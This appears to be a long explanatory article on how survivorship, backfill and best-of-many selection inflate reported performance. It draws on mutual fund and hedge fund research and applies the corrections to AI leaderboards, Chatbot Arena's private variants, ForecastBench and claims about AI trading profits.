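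*Patient stratification for determining optimal second and third line therapy*, a trial of diabetes drugs, uses the size of the effect, its standard error and the fraction of data missing to calculate the point at which significance changes. To compare two systems this way, the evaluator can subtract the lead from 1.96 standard errors and divide by the fraction of tasks missing. With a lead of 4 points, a standard error of 1.2 points and 10% of tasks missing, the result is about −16. If the effect of the missing tasks is added to the measured lead, the lead stays significant unless the leading system would have done at least 16 points worse than its rival on those tasks.

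Someone still has to judge which side of a tipping point the true value falls on, and audits of similar systems can help. For example, GPT-5 mini and Gemini were right 20–36% of the time when forced to guess, so a claim that requires 69% accuracy on declined factual questions deserves suspicion.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the evaluator can observe.

| What the evaluator has | What to use |
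|---|---|
| Coverage and accuracy only | Worst-case bounds, and a tipping point for each claim |
| A working system that can safely attempt declined tasks | Random audit |
| Detailed features of every task, and a system that sometimes answers each kind | Doubly robust weighting |
| The same, plus a threshold varied at random | Selection model, with bounds for the tasks no threshold reached |
| No count of the missing tasks | None of these until the count exists |

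An evaluator who can use more than one of these methods should choose the audit, because random selection keeps unrecorded differences in difficulty from biasing the estimate. Those who must rely on weighting or a selection model should publish the worst-case bounds next to the estimate, so readers can see how much of its precision comes from assumptions.

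## Correcting for records that end: the evidence from investment funds

Investment funds are the best-measured case of attrition because researchers can usually recover what a fund earned before it closed, though not what it would have earned afterward. Mutual funds, which pool the money of many small investors, calculate a price every trading day, and old directories list the funds on sale in a given year. A researcher can trace the funds on such a list that have since vanished and compare the survivors' average return with the average for all the funds listed. The difference is the overstatement from counting only survivors, which evaluators of AI systems mostly have to estimate.

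### The overstatement in mutual fund records

Malkiel (1995), in *Returns from Investing in Equity Mutual Funds 1971 to 1991*, used the returns of every US equity fund that existed in each year. From 1982 to 1991, funds that lasted the whole decade gained an average of 17.09% a year, while all funds averaged 15.69%. The survivors' average overstated the average fund's return by 1.4 percentage points a year. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained 17.52% a year over that decade. An investor who saw only the survivors would have thought that the average fund nearly matched the market, when it trailed by 1.83 points a year.

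Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) followed the funds that existed at the end of 1976 until 1993. Many funds end by merging into another, so they used the merger terms to calculate what investors received. According to the IAA Active Managers Council's *Rethinking Survivorship Bias in Active/Passive Comparisons* (2021), they tracked a dollar invested in each fund and, after a merger, continued the record with the combined fund's returns. They estimated survivorship bias for several horizons and performance measures. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, puts the range of estimates at zero to two percentage points a year and cites 0.8 points from a separate study by Brown and Goetzmann.

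The most detailed evidence comes from a later article with the same title, *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002), which covered all known diversified US equity funds from 1962 to 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end of the period: 417 had merged with another fund, 258 had liquidated and 50 had left the data for other reasons. The funds that disappeared had underperformed the survivors by about four percentage points a year.

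These figures can be used to check the overstatement formula, which multiplies the missing share by the performance gap. The vanished funds made up 35% of the total. Their returns, measured relative to funds with the same investment objective, were 0.36 points a month lower than the survivors'. The formula therefore gives an overstatement of 0.126 points a month, close to the 0.13 that Carhart and colleagues report.

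That is about 1.5 points a year, but it counts each fund once, however briefly the fund existed. Carhart and colleagues also averaged across funds within each month and then across months, so that a fund affected the average only while it was open. For this comparison they used a stricter measure of performance, alpha, which is the return left over after allowing for the kinds of stocks a fund holds. The overstatement in alpha was 0.11 points a month when each fund counted once, and 0.08 points a month, or roughly one point a year, when they averaged by month.

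Carhart and colleagues could not find returns for 53 of the vanished funds, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source, so they note that the true bias is probably a little larger than their estimate. For 1991 to 2020, Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* gives the median alpha as −0.84% a year among surviving US equity funds and −1.44% among all funds. Dimensional sells funds, but the difference of 0.60 percentage points is in line with the academic estimates.

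### Why the bias grows with the length of the record

Survivorship bias is one percentage point a year for a long record. Carhart and colleagues took every possible sample of each length from their 34 years of data and compared survivors with all funds. The table gives average annual returns relative to funds with the same objective.

| Length of record | Survivors | All funds | Overstatement, points a year |
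|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66 |
| 20 years | 1.02% | 0.08% | 0.94 |
| 34 years | 1.30% | 0.24% | 1.06 |

The bias grows because fund companies usually judge a fund on several years of returns. A fund that did terribly in the last year of the record is probably still open, so that year still counts in the survivors' average. A fund that did equally badly ten years earlier has had time to close, and the survivors' average then leaves out its bad year. The bias grows more slowly once most of the record is old enough for the closures to have happened.

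Carhart and colleagues prove that the bias would not grow with the length of the record if companies closed funds based on a single year's performance. They also simulated an industry in which every fund has the same skill and about 3.5% of funds close each year. When closures depended on one year of performance, the bias was 0.40 points for a record of any length. When they depended on five years, it was 0.20 points for a one-year record, 0.50 for a five-year record and 0.66 for a thirty-year record. These biases came entirely from luck, since the simulated funds were equally skilled. The real bias over long periods was larger, perhaps because some of the funds that closed were worse or charged higher fees.

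Compounding increases the error from survivorship bias. If surviving funds earned 7% a year and all funds earned 6%, an investor who relied on the survivors' figure would overestimate the value of a twenty-year investment by about a fifth.

The share of missing funds also grows with time. S&P Dow Jones Indices reports fund closures in its SPIVA scorecards, which compare professionally managed funds with market indexes. Its *SPIVA New Zealand Year-End 2025* found that only one of 118 funds closed during the year, but 16% had disappeared over ten years and 47% over fifteen. In *SPIVA Canada Mid-Year 2026*, Nelesen, Hyman and Flaherty (2026) reported that 37.5% of all funds and 43.9% of Canadian equity funds disappeared over ten years. At the 3.6% annual rate in the older US data, about 31% of funds would disappear in ten years.

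A young record can therefore look nearly free of survivorship bias because the weak products haven't closed yet. The bias appears later, when somebody reconstructs the past from the products still open.

### False persistence and false reversals

Survivorship can also make luck look like lasting skill. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) responded to evidence that a fund's past returns predict its future ones. They used numerical examples to show that fund closures could produce a pattern that strong without any skill. They did not measure the size of the bias in one set of funds.

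The mechanism depends on some funds taking more risk than others. Suppose 100 steady funds gain or lose 2% each year and 100 volatile funds gain or lose 20%, with equal chances. Companies close any fund that loses 20% in a year. After two years, all the steady funds remain, along with about 25 volatile funds that gained 20% twice. Among the survivors, the 25 best funds in the first year are also the 25 best in the second. In the full record, however, about 50 volatile funds gained 20% in the first year, and half of them lost 20% in the second.

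A different closing rule produces the opposite illusion, in which losers seem to recover and winners seem to decline. Suppose every fund is equally volatile and companies close only those that lose money two years in a row. Any first-year loser still in the record must have gained in the second year, whereas only half of the first-year winners did.

Real funds differ in risk, and companies tend to judge them over several years, so both effects operate at once. To find out which is stronger, Carhart and colleagues sorted funds into ten groups each year by past performance and measured the next year's returns. In the complete data, the best group earned much more than the worst, although the kinds of stocks the funds held explained most of the gap. The gap was considerably smaller among survivors alone. So for US mutual funds, looking only at survivors made performance seem less persistent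 than it was.

A test of persistence can introduce this problem even if the data include closed funds. If a researcher ranks funds on five years of returns and compares the ranking with returns over the next five, any fund that closes in the second period drops out of the comparison. Carhart calls this look-ahead bias, because the test requires a fund to survive past the ranking date. Carhart and colleagues reduced it by including each closing fund's returns until the fund disappeared.

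Another solution is to fix the list of funds at the start and give closures their own row in the results. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, does this for US funds. Of the large-cap funds (those holding shares in big companies) that were in the top half in 2021, 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, against 6.25% expected by chance. Malkiel, however, found considerable persistence in the 1970s, though not in the 1980s.

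### Counting every closed fund as a loser

SPIVA treats closed funds much as the intention-to-diagnose rule treats unreadable scans. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) explains that the denominator is the number of funds available at the start of the period, and that any fund that merged or liquidated counts as having underperformed. Among US large-cap core funds, closed funds account for most of the underperformance over 20 years but less than half of it over one year.

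The rule correctly gives the chance that a fund bought at the start is still open and ahead of its index at the end. It is a worse measure of how well managers invested, because a fund that beat its index for nine years and then merged counts as a loser. Closure is also an unreliable sign of poor returns. Ganti and colleagues ranked US equity funds by their returns up to the end of 2020 and tracked them for the next five years.

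| Earlier performance | Merged or liquidated | Changed style |
|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | 9.8% | 21.6% |
| Second quarter | 12.5% | 27.7% |
| Third quarter | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| Worst quarter | 23.1% | 26.6% |

The worst funds were more than twice as likely to close as the best, but about one in ten of the best closed too. The last column shows that more than a fifth of the funds in every group left their original category by changing investment style, for example by moving from small companies to large ones. An evaluator who tracks only closures would miss these exits. AI products can leave a category in the same way, for instance if an operator relabels a general agent as a coding assistant.

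Fund managers have objected to the SPIVA rule. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) describes a study by Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley, which the association's Active Managers Council supported. The study found that 43% of the money in US equity funds outperformed over the five years to 2024, while SPIVA's figure was 15% of funds. For high-yield bond funds, the figures were 86% of the money and 46% of funds.

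Those gaps don't measure the effect of the closure rule alone, because the study changed three things at once. It used each closed fund's performance before it closed, weighted funds by size, and compared them with passive funds that people can buy rather than with indexes. Weighting alone can make a large difference. Ganti reports that large-cap core funds returned an average of 14.3% in 2025 when every fund counts equally and 19.7% when funds are weighted by assets. The critics are right that a closed fund's known returns are better evidence than an automatic verdict of failure, but their 43% refers to dollars, not funds.

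Worst-case bounds show when the closure rule matters. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026) reports that, of the US large-growth funds on sale two decades ago, 66% have closed and fewer than 1% outperformed. If every closed fund had been ahead when it closed, the success rate could be as high as 67%. That is very unlikely, because fewer than 3% of the surviving funds outperformed, and closed funds probably did no better. Similarly, Morningstar (2026) found that the median surviving fund had negative excess returns over ten years in all three US large-cap categories. In cases like these, treating closed funds as losers hardly changes the conclusion.

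### Hedge funds and backfill

Hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy people, have a worse problem because they choose whether to report to the commercial databases that researchers use. A manager may run a fund for two years, join a database only if the returns are good, and then add those two years to its records, a practice called backfill. A manager whose first two years went badly may never join, so the backfilled returns come mostly from funds that started well.

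Fung and Hsieh (2000), in *Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds*, measured survivorship bias and backfill bias in the TASS database for 1994 to 1998. Leaving out the funds that had stopped reporting raised average returns by about 3 percentage points a year. To estimate backfill bias, they deleted the first 12 months of each fund's record, which lowered the average by about 1.4 points a year.

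In a later working paper (2006), Ibbotson and Chen found a much larger combined effect in the same database. They calculated average returns from January 1995 to April 2006 in three ways.

| Data used | Average return a year, after fees |
|---|---|
| Surviving funds, with backfilled returns | 16.45% |
| All funds, with backfilled returns | 13.62% |
| All funds, without backfilled returns | 8.98% |

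The two corrections removed 7.47 points, almost half of the original figure, and backfill accounted for more of this than dead funds did. The backfill estimate was much higher than Fung and Hsieh's partly because Ibbotson and Chen deleted all returns from before a fund joined the database, not just a standard 12 months. The published version, *The ABCs of Hedge Funds* (2011), by Ibbotson, Chen and Zhu, extended the data to 2009 and put the corrected return at 7.7% a year.

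Deleting backfilled returns may correct too much. These returns come from the beginning of a fund's life, when it is small, and small funds may really do better because they can trade without moving prices. If so, the deletion removes some true performance along with the bias. But funds added these returns voluntarily, mainly after good results, so the returns can't show how good young funds are in general, and leaving them out is safer.

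### Funds that stop reporting because they do well

Some hedge funds leave a database because they are successful. Managers report partly to attract investors, so a manager who already has as much money as the strategy can handle has little reason to keep reporting. The missing returns are then better than the reported ones, so the database understates performance rather than overstating it.

How much the average return of funds that keep reporting overstates the average for all funds depends on how the funds that stopped performed. Suppose funds that keep reporting earn 6% and a fifth of all funds stop. If three-quarters of those that stop lose 10% and a quarter earn 20%, their average return is −2.5%, and the overstatement is 0.2 × 8.5, or 1.7 points. Assuming that every fund that stopped had lost 10% would give an overstatement of 3.2 points, nearly twice the true figure.

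Agarwal, Fos and Jiang (2013), in *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings*, estimated returns from the stock holdings that large US investment managers must file every quarter, whether or not they report returns to a database. They matched these filings to five databases, which let them track funds outside the databases. Funds tended to begin reporting after unusually good returns, which did not last. After funds stopped reporting, returns got worse and investors withdrew money. So on average, exits hid bad results, even though some funds probably left at a high point. The estimates are approximate because the filings omit much of what hedge funds do, such as betting against stocks.

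More generally, evaluators should find a second record that the operator doesn't control. For a support agent, this could be the customer's own ticket system.

### Incubated funds

Mutual funds have their own form of backfill. A company can start several small funds with its own money, wait a few years, open the successful ones to the public and close the rest. Developers do something similar when they test private variants of a model and release the best.

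Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat comparable funds by 3.5 percentage points a year, adjusted for risk. The advantage disappeared after the funds opened to the public, but it still helped the fund companies because the newly opened funds attracted more money than others did.

Evans found that excluding the early years of every fund eliminates the bias from incubated returns. So does excluding returns from before a fund had a ticker, the code that identifies it to the public. Excluding very small funds does not eliminate the bias, so a date of public availability works better than a proxy such as size.

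### What to assume about the last return

Records of closed funds and companies often lack the final return, which may be the worst one. *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data* (Shumway, 1997) examined these missing returns for stocks that an exchange had removed for reasons such as bankruptcy. The standard US database usually had no return for the period after removal, and researchers who left it out in effect assumed that shareholders had sold at the last exchange price. Shumway found later prices for some of these stocks and estimated an average loss of about 30%.

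That figure would be much too harsh for most mutual funds. A fund that holds shares in a hundred healthy companies can close without losing anything, because it can sell the shares and return the money. Carhart and colleagues note that mergers and liquidations need shareholder approval, which takes months, and conclude that missing final returns probably resemble the last ones recorded. A hedge fund that collapses after borrowing heavily is more like the bankrupt company. The evaluator should base the assumed loss on similar cases whose outcomes are known, and report how much the answer changes under other assumptions.

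Statistical models are a poor substitute for tracing the funds. Carhart and colleagues tried Heckman's selection model on their survivors-only data to analyze how performance relates to a fund's characteristics. They warn that errors in the model's assumptions may be a serious problem.

### The correction on ten funds over three years

The correction has five steps:

1. List every fund that existed during the period, including those that closed or stopped reporting.
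2. Follow each one to its last known return.
3. Assign a final return where a fund closed and nobody knows the result.
4. Delete returns from before the fund joined the record.
5. Average across funds within each year, then average the years.

The table gives invented returns for ten funds. Parentheses mark backfilled returns, and a question mark means the fund closed during the year and its return for that year is unknown.

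| Fund | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 6% | 7% | Reported throughout |
| B | 5% | 9% | 4% | Reported throughout |
| C | 10% | 3% | 8% | Reported throughout |
| D | 6% | 7% | 5% | Reported throughout |
| E | (14%) | (12%) | 3% | Joined the database at the start of year 3 |
| F | (11%) | 5% | 6% | Joined the database at the start of year 2 |
| G | 2% | −6% | none | Merged at the end of year 2 |
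| H | −4% | ? | none | Closed in year 2 |
| I | 3% | 1% | ? | Closed in year 3 |
| J | 12% | 10% | none | Stopped reporting after year 2 but stayed open |

At the end of year 3, the database's current list contains only funds A to F, whose average return is 7.2% a year. The next table starts from that figure and applies the corrections one at a time, with an assumed final return of −10% for funds H and I.

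| Returns included | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds A to F, as published | 9.0% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Plus G to J, up to their last known returns | 6.7% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Plus final returns for H and I | 6.7% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Minus backfilled returns | 5.3% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3.8% |

The published figure is nearly double the corrected one. Adding the four missing funds changed the year 3 average only after H and I were assigned final returns, because none of the four had a known result for that year. The corrected average therefore depends heavily on the assumed final return, falling from 4.6% with a return of zero to 2.1% with Shumway's −30%.

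Fund J's year 3 return is unknown, but the fund is still open, so there is no reason to assign it a closing loss. If it earned 9%, the corrected average rises from 3.8% to 4.0%, and if it lost 5%, the average falls to 3.4%. Treating J as a failure and assigning it a return of −10% would lower the average to 3.2%.

The table ends fund G's record at the merger, which is right for judging G's managers. To measure what G's investors earned, one would continue the record with the returns of the fund that took G over, as Elton, Gruber and Blake did. If that was fund A, G's investors earned 7% in year 3, and the corrected average rises to 3.9%.

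The last step prevents an error in the opposite direction. *Eliminating Biases in Evaluating Mutual Fund Performance from a Survivorship Free Sample* warns that standard methods can remain biased even when the data include every closed fund. This can happen when some funds close after bad luck, before good luck can offset it. Suppose 100 funds have no skill and gain or lose 10% each year with equal chances, and companies close every fund that loses in the first year. About 50 funds close with an average return of −10%. Of the rest, about 25 gain again in the second year and average 10%, while about 25 lose and average zero. The 100 fund averages have a mean of about −2.5%, although the true expected return is zero. Averaging across funds within each year first gives the correct result of zero for both years.

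### Which steps carry over to AI records

An evaluator of AI systems can copy most of the procedure by listing every system an operator offered on a past date, keeping closed systems in the average up to their last result, and deleting results from before each system was publicly available. Including closed systems should not be controversial, since voluntary reporting standards for investment managers already require firms to keep closed accounts in their past results. Averaging within each period first is as useful for agents as for funds, because an operator may retire an agent after a single unlucky month.

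Dates need more care with AI systems than with funds, because a fund joins a database on one day, while a developer can run an old benchmark on a new model and add the score to a chart at any time. Such a score is backfill if the developer would have left out a bad one, so the evaluator needs to know whether the developer committed to publishing the result before seeing it.

The biggest difference between funds and AI systems is that a fund can't abstain. It has a return every day, on the same scale as other funds, even if its manager only holds cash, so fund researchers have to correct only for attrition. Including every AI system in an evaluation doesn't help much if each one declined its hardest tasks.

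Funds also face the same market at the same time, so subtracting an index's return roughly adjusts for how hard the period was. Agents have no such index. To average a discontinued agent's results with its replacement's, the evaluator first needs tasks that both attempted or a difficulty adjustment like ForecastBench's.

The final-loss step is the weakest part of the analogy. Shumway could estimate a 30% loss because some delisted stocks continued to trade and their prices were available. No comparable estimate exists for AI systems that operators withdraw, and the operator may hold the only log of the last weeks. An evaluator without access to that log should calculate a tipping point for those weeks.

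Missing systems distort rankings as well as averages. *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* (2018) criticizes investors for judging strategies only against the complete records of survivors, and seeks a correction they can apply to an individual strategy. Suppose a fund ranks 50th of 100 survivors, and another 50 funds closed after doing worse. The fund is in the top third of the original 150 but looks average among the survivors. For the same reason, a model in the middle of a leaderboard can look worse than it is if the leaderboard removes old or weak entries.

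The size of the bias in mutual funds shouldn't be applied to AI systems. Mutual funds tend to hold similar stocks, and only 3.6% a year disappeared in the older US data, which would remove about a fifth in six years. By Morningstar's count, seven of twelve AI-run exchange-traded funds have closed in roughly that time. If those seven had trailed the other five by four points a year, the gap Carhart and colleagues found for ordinary funds, the survivors' average would overstate the group's return by 2.3 points a year. That is more than twice the long-run bias in mutual funds, even with the same performance gap, because a much larger share of the AI funds has closed.

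## Closed products, retired models and the best of many attempts

An AI company can raise its success rate by closing its weak products, without improving any of the others. Suppose a company sells five agents, which handle 12,000 tasks in a year, and closes two of them at the end of the year.

| Agent | Tasks | Done well | Success rate | At the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 5,400 | 90% | Kept |
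| Customer support | 3,000 | 2,550 | 85% | Kept |
| Research | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | Kept |
| Legal drafting | 1,500 | 900 | 60% | Closed |
| Travel booking | 500 | 275 | 55% | Closed |

If the company then removes the closed agents from its record, its average for that same year goes up.

| Average | Before the closures | After the closures | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every product counts equally | 74.0% | 85.0% | 11.0 points |
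| Every task counts equally | 82.7% | 87.5% | 4.8 points |

The overstatement formula gives both increases. The closed agents were 40% of the products, and their average success rate was 27.5 points below that of the others, so leaving them out raises the average across products by 11 points (0.40 × 27.5). But they handled only a sixth of the tasks, so the increase is smaller when every task counts equally.

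The average by product is more useful to someone deciding whether to try the company's next agent, because it describes how well the company's agents usually work. The average by task describes how well the company served its customers. Counting by task doesn't always give the smaller overstatement. If the legal agent had handled 15,000 tasks at the same success rate, the company's average by task would have been 70.7% before the closures, and removing the two agents would have raised it by 16.8 points. Counting by task can also hide a product that failed so quickly that few customers used it.

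### Closure for poor results and replacement by a better model

Companies also retire models because they have better ones. On July 8, 2026, Android Developers' *Changelog* recorded that a benchmark for Android programming had added Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and archived Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The archived models may have performed well for their time.

A retired model's record is a poor guide to how its replacement will perform. If a support agent succeeded on 70% of its tickets and its successor succeeds on 88% of the same number, the average of 79% matches neither agent's success rate. A buyer should rely on the successor's own record, even if it is short. The old record still matters for judging whether the company's past claims were true. If the company advertised 90% for the agent that achieved 70%, that claim was false even if the new model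 is better.

Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of retirement apart, because a company can describe any closure as an upgrade. But they can check whether the successor accepts the same tasks. If a new legal agent refuses to draft contracts, which the old one did badly, the company has closed part of the product. An evaluator can also run the successor on a random sample of the old tasks. Using only the tasks the old agent failed would make the successor look too good, since even an unchanged agent would probably get some right on a second try.

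Retiring a model can also distort the scores of the models that remain. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The site calculates each model's score from which opponents it beat. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in votes, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of downloadable ones.

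A retired model's old votes still count, but it gets no new ones, which can distort the rankings if users start asking different kinds of questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When they retired D before the second kind became common, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, so it ranked higher than it should have. They chose these win rates, so the simulation shows how the distortion works but not how large it was on the real site.

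### How much the best of N attempts overstates

An operator can also discard weak attempts before the public sees them, as fund companies do when they incubate funds. Suppose an operator tests N equally good versions of a system and publishes only the best score. Each score is the true success rate plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

The chance that one version's luck is below x standard errors is Φ(x), the area under the normal curve to the left of x. If each version's luck is independent, the chance that all N are below x is Φ(x)ᴺ. The median of the best score is the point where this chance is one half. For ten versions, Φ(x) must be 0.933, which gives x = 1.50, so the published score is as likely as not to be at least 1.5 standard errors too high.

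The average is slightly higher than the median because the best score is occasionally very lucky. With φ for the height of the normal curve, it is

expected inflation = σ × ∫ x·N·φ(x)·Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx.

The table applies this to a system with a true success rate of 70%. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points on a test of 200 tasks and 1.0 percentage point on a test of 2,000.

| Versions tried | Inflation in standard errors | Test of 200 tasks | Test of 2,000 tasks |
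|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 points | 2.6 points |

The first few attempts inflate the best score the most. Going from one version to ten raises the expected best score by about 1.5 standard errors, and going from ten to a hundred raises it by only one more. A reader who knows that an operator tried "a few dozen" versions can therefore make a decent correction without the exact number.

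The inflation is smaller if all the versions take the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the figures in the table are multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71.

The bias is also smaller if some versions really are better. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that differences in quality never increase the bias, and that it vanishes as the test gets longer if one version is truly the best. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that some researchers measure the bias by comparing the winning score with the true score of the best version, while others compare it with the true score of the version that won. A buyer needs the second comparison, because they will get the version that won. The bias under that comparison is also largest when the versions are equally good,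 since the winner can't have had more luck than the luckiest version.

If the versions' true scores also follow a normal curve, with standard deviation τ, then a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average version is real. When true differences and luck are equally large, half of the lead should disappear on a fresh test.

Leaderboards have this bias even if every developer submits one model once, because sorting the scores puts lucky models near the top. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) offers a correction that repeatedly resamples the tasks to estimate how much luck raises the score at each rank. The correction uses only the models on the leaderboard, so it can't account for versions that a developer tried and never listed.

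### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they released. Singh and colleagues used about 5,800 votes collected from the site between January and March 2025 to identify 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

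Separately, Meta's Llama 4 score came from a different version of the model than the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard site said the version it had listed was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then added the downloadable version.

Estimates of how much private testing inflates a score differ greatly. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but report the result in two ways that don't fit together. One passage says that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and another says that testing 20 raises it by about 50. By the formula above, the first implies a standard deviation of 65 points among the variants' scores and the second implies 27. (A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.)

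LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers picked the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 tests, with 3,000 votes each, raises the score by about 11 points. That implies a standard error of about 5 points, so publishing the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 10 points.

In a live test, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a difference in quality. But the test was meant to show that a developer could publish only the higher score and rank above those four models. The margins of about 21 points imply a standard error near 11, so publishing the best of 27 equally good variants would inflate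 the score by about 22 points.

Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the variants.

If the variants are equally good, then, an inflation of 10 to 20 points is more believable than one of 100. LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But "better" here means better at winning votes on this site. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different proportions of data from the site. The copy trained with none won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on prompts taken from the site. The copy trained with 70% won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (65.9%, compared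 with 66.5%). LMArena points out that an AI model judged those comparisons, so they don't measure the effect on real votes. The results still suggest that a developer can improve a model on this kind of prompt without improving it elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. LMArena chose a milder remedy. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on September 18, 2025, the site began to mark the scores of models first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on them after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rules as of April 2026, keeps the label and still allows developers to test several private variants and withdraw them. It also says the site keeps a public list of retired models, which addresses another of the researchers'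 complaints.

Fresh votes are a good remedy for the inflated score, because nobody selected the model for doing well in them. They work more slowly if the old votes still count. In that case, an inflation of 11 points from 3,000 private votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 fresh votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. Readers can't calculate the inflation themselves while a score is labelled preliminary, because the label doesn't show how many variants the developer tried.

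### 527 tests against the market price

The number of attempts matters just as much when an analyst searches a long list of forecasters for one that beats the market. In August 2026, Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

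The correction is necessary because a forecaster exactly as good as the market will look significantly better 2.5% of the time by luck. Among 527 such forecasters, about 13 would. Most of the entries were clearly worse than the market, so Dominus counted only the 90 that might be its equal, among which luck would produce about two apparent winners. There were two: a system from Cassi AI, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters, with 0.017. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the forecaster had no advantage.)

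Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of all findings. With 527 tests, the best p-value must be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, to count as a finding by itself. Cassi's p-value was about 40 times that threshold.

This result depends on correcting for wins and losses separately. Pooling them would relax the p-value threshold to about 0.04 because of the 442 clear losers, and both apparent winners would pass even with their p-values doubled to allow for either direction. Separate correction is more sensible here because the number of bad forecasters should not lower the standard of evidence for identifying a good one.

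Dominus argues that the two uncorrected p-values are still fair evidence, since other people had singled out both forecasters before the test. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for ranking above the superforecasters on market questions. Testing a system again on largely the same results that got it picked doesn't remove the luck in those results.

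The test was also harder than it sounds because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, not the ten-day-old price that entrants received. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a better Brier score than the older one (0.0767 versus 0.0843), so some entries may have improved on the price they received and still lost to the newer one. But this explains only some of the losses. On the published leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries did no better than the newer price, and 204, about three-quarters of all entries, did no better than they would have by copying the older one.

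### The AI that turned $35 into $2 million

Claims about trading profits are harder to judge than leaderboards because nobody publishes a list of the traders who failed. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, July 2026) reports that a startup founder at a prediction-market conference described an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Alexander believes the claim. The same article says that a company called Preseen claimed to have multiplied its money on Kalshi by 100,000. If this is the same claim, the figures don't match, because $2 million is only about 57,000 times $35.

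If the $2 million is real, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. With fair bets, no strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying its stake by 57,000, because otherwise the average bettor would make a profit. One such success by luck would therefore take about 57,000 accounts with $35 in each, or $2 million in total.

Reckless betting with a modest advantage would take far fewer attempts. Sixteen doublings turn $35 into $2.3 million. The table shows how many accounts it would take, on average, for one to win 16 even-money bets in a row, staking everything each time.

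| Chance of winning each bet | Accounts needed for one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65,536 |
| 55% | about 14,000 |
| 60% | about 3,500 |
| 70% | about 300 |

A careful bettor could get there with a single account. Someone who wins 60% of even-money bets and stakes a fifth of their money each time would typically need about 540 bets, which is two or three a day for seven months. This assumes they could always place a large enough bet at the same odds, which gets harder as the account grows.

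To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many accounts, bots and strategies the company had started, including those that lost everything, and to see the full list of bets and deposits. Five hundred moderate bets would be good evidence of skill, unlike a few enormous ones. If the company added money along the way, the starting $35 means little. The number of other people trying the same thing also matters, because founders whose bots lost everything have less reason to talk about them at a conference.

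Preseen has a public record in competitions where the losers are also visible. It came third in Metaculus's spring 2026 cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with the company. Its two bots also came second and fifth in the spring bot tournament, so its record there isn't just the better of two attempts. These results make it more plausible that Preseen has some advantage, but they don't verify the profit. The ForecastBench results also suggest that beating other forecasters is easier than beating a market price.

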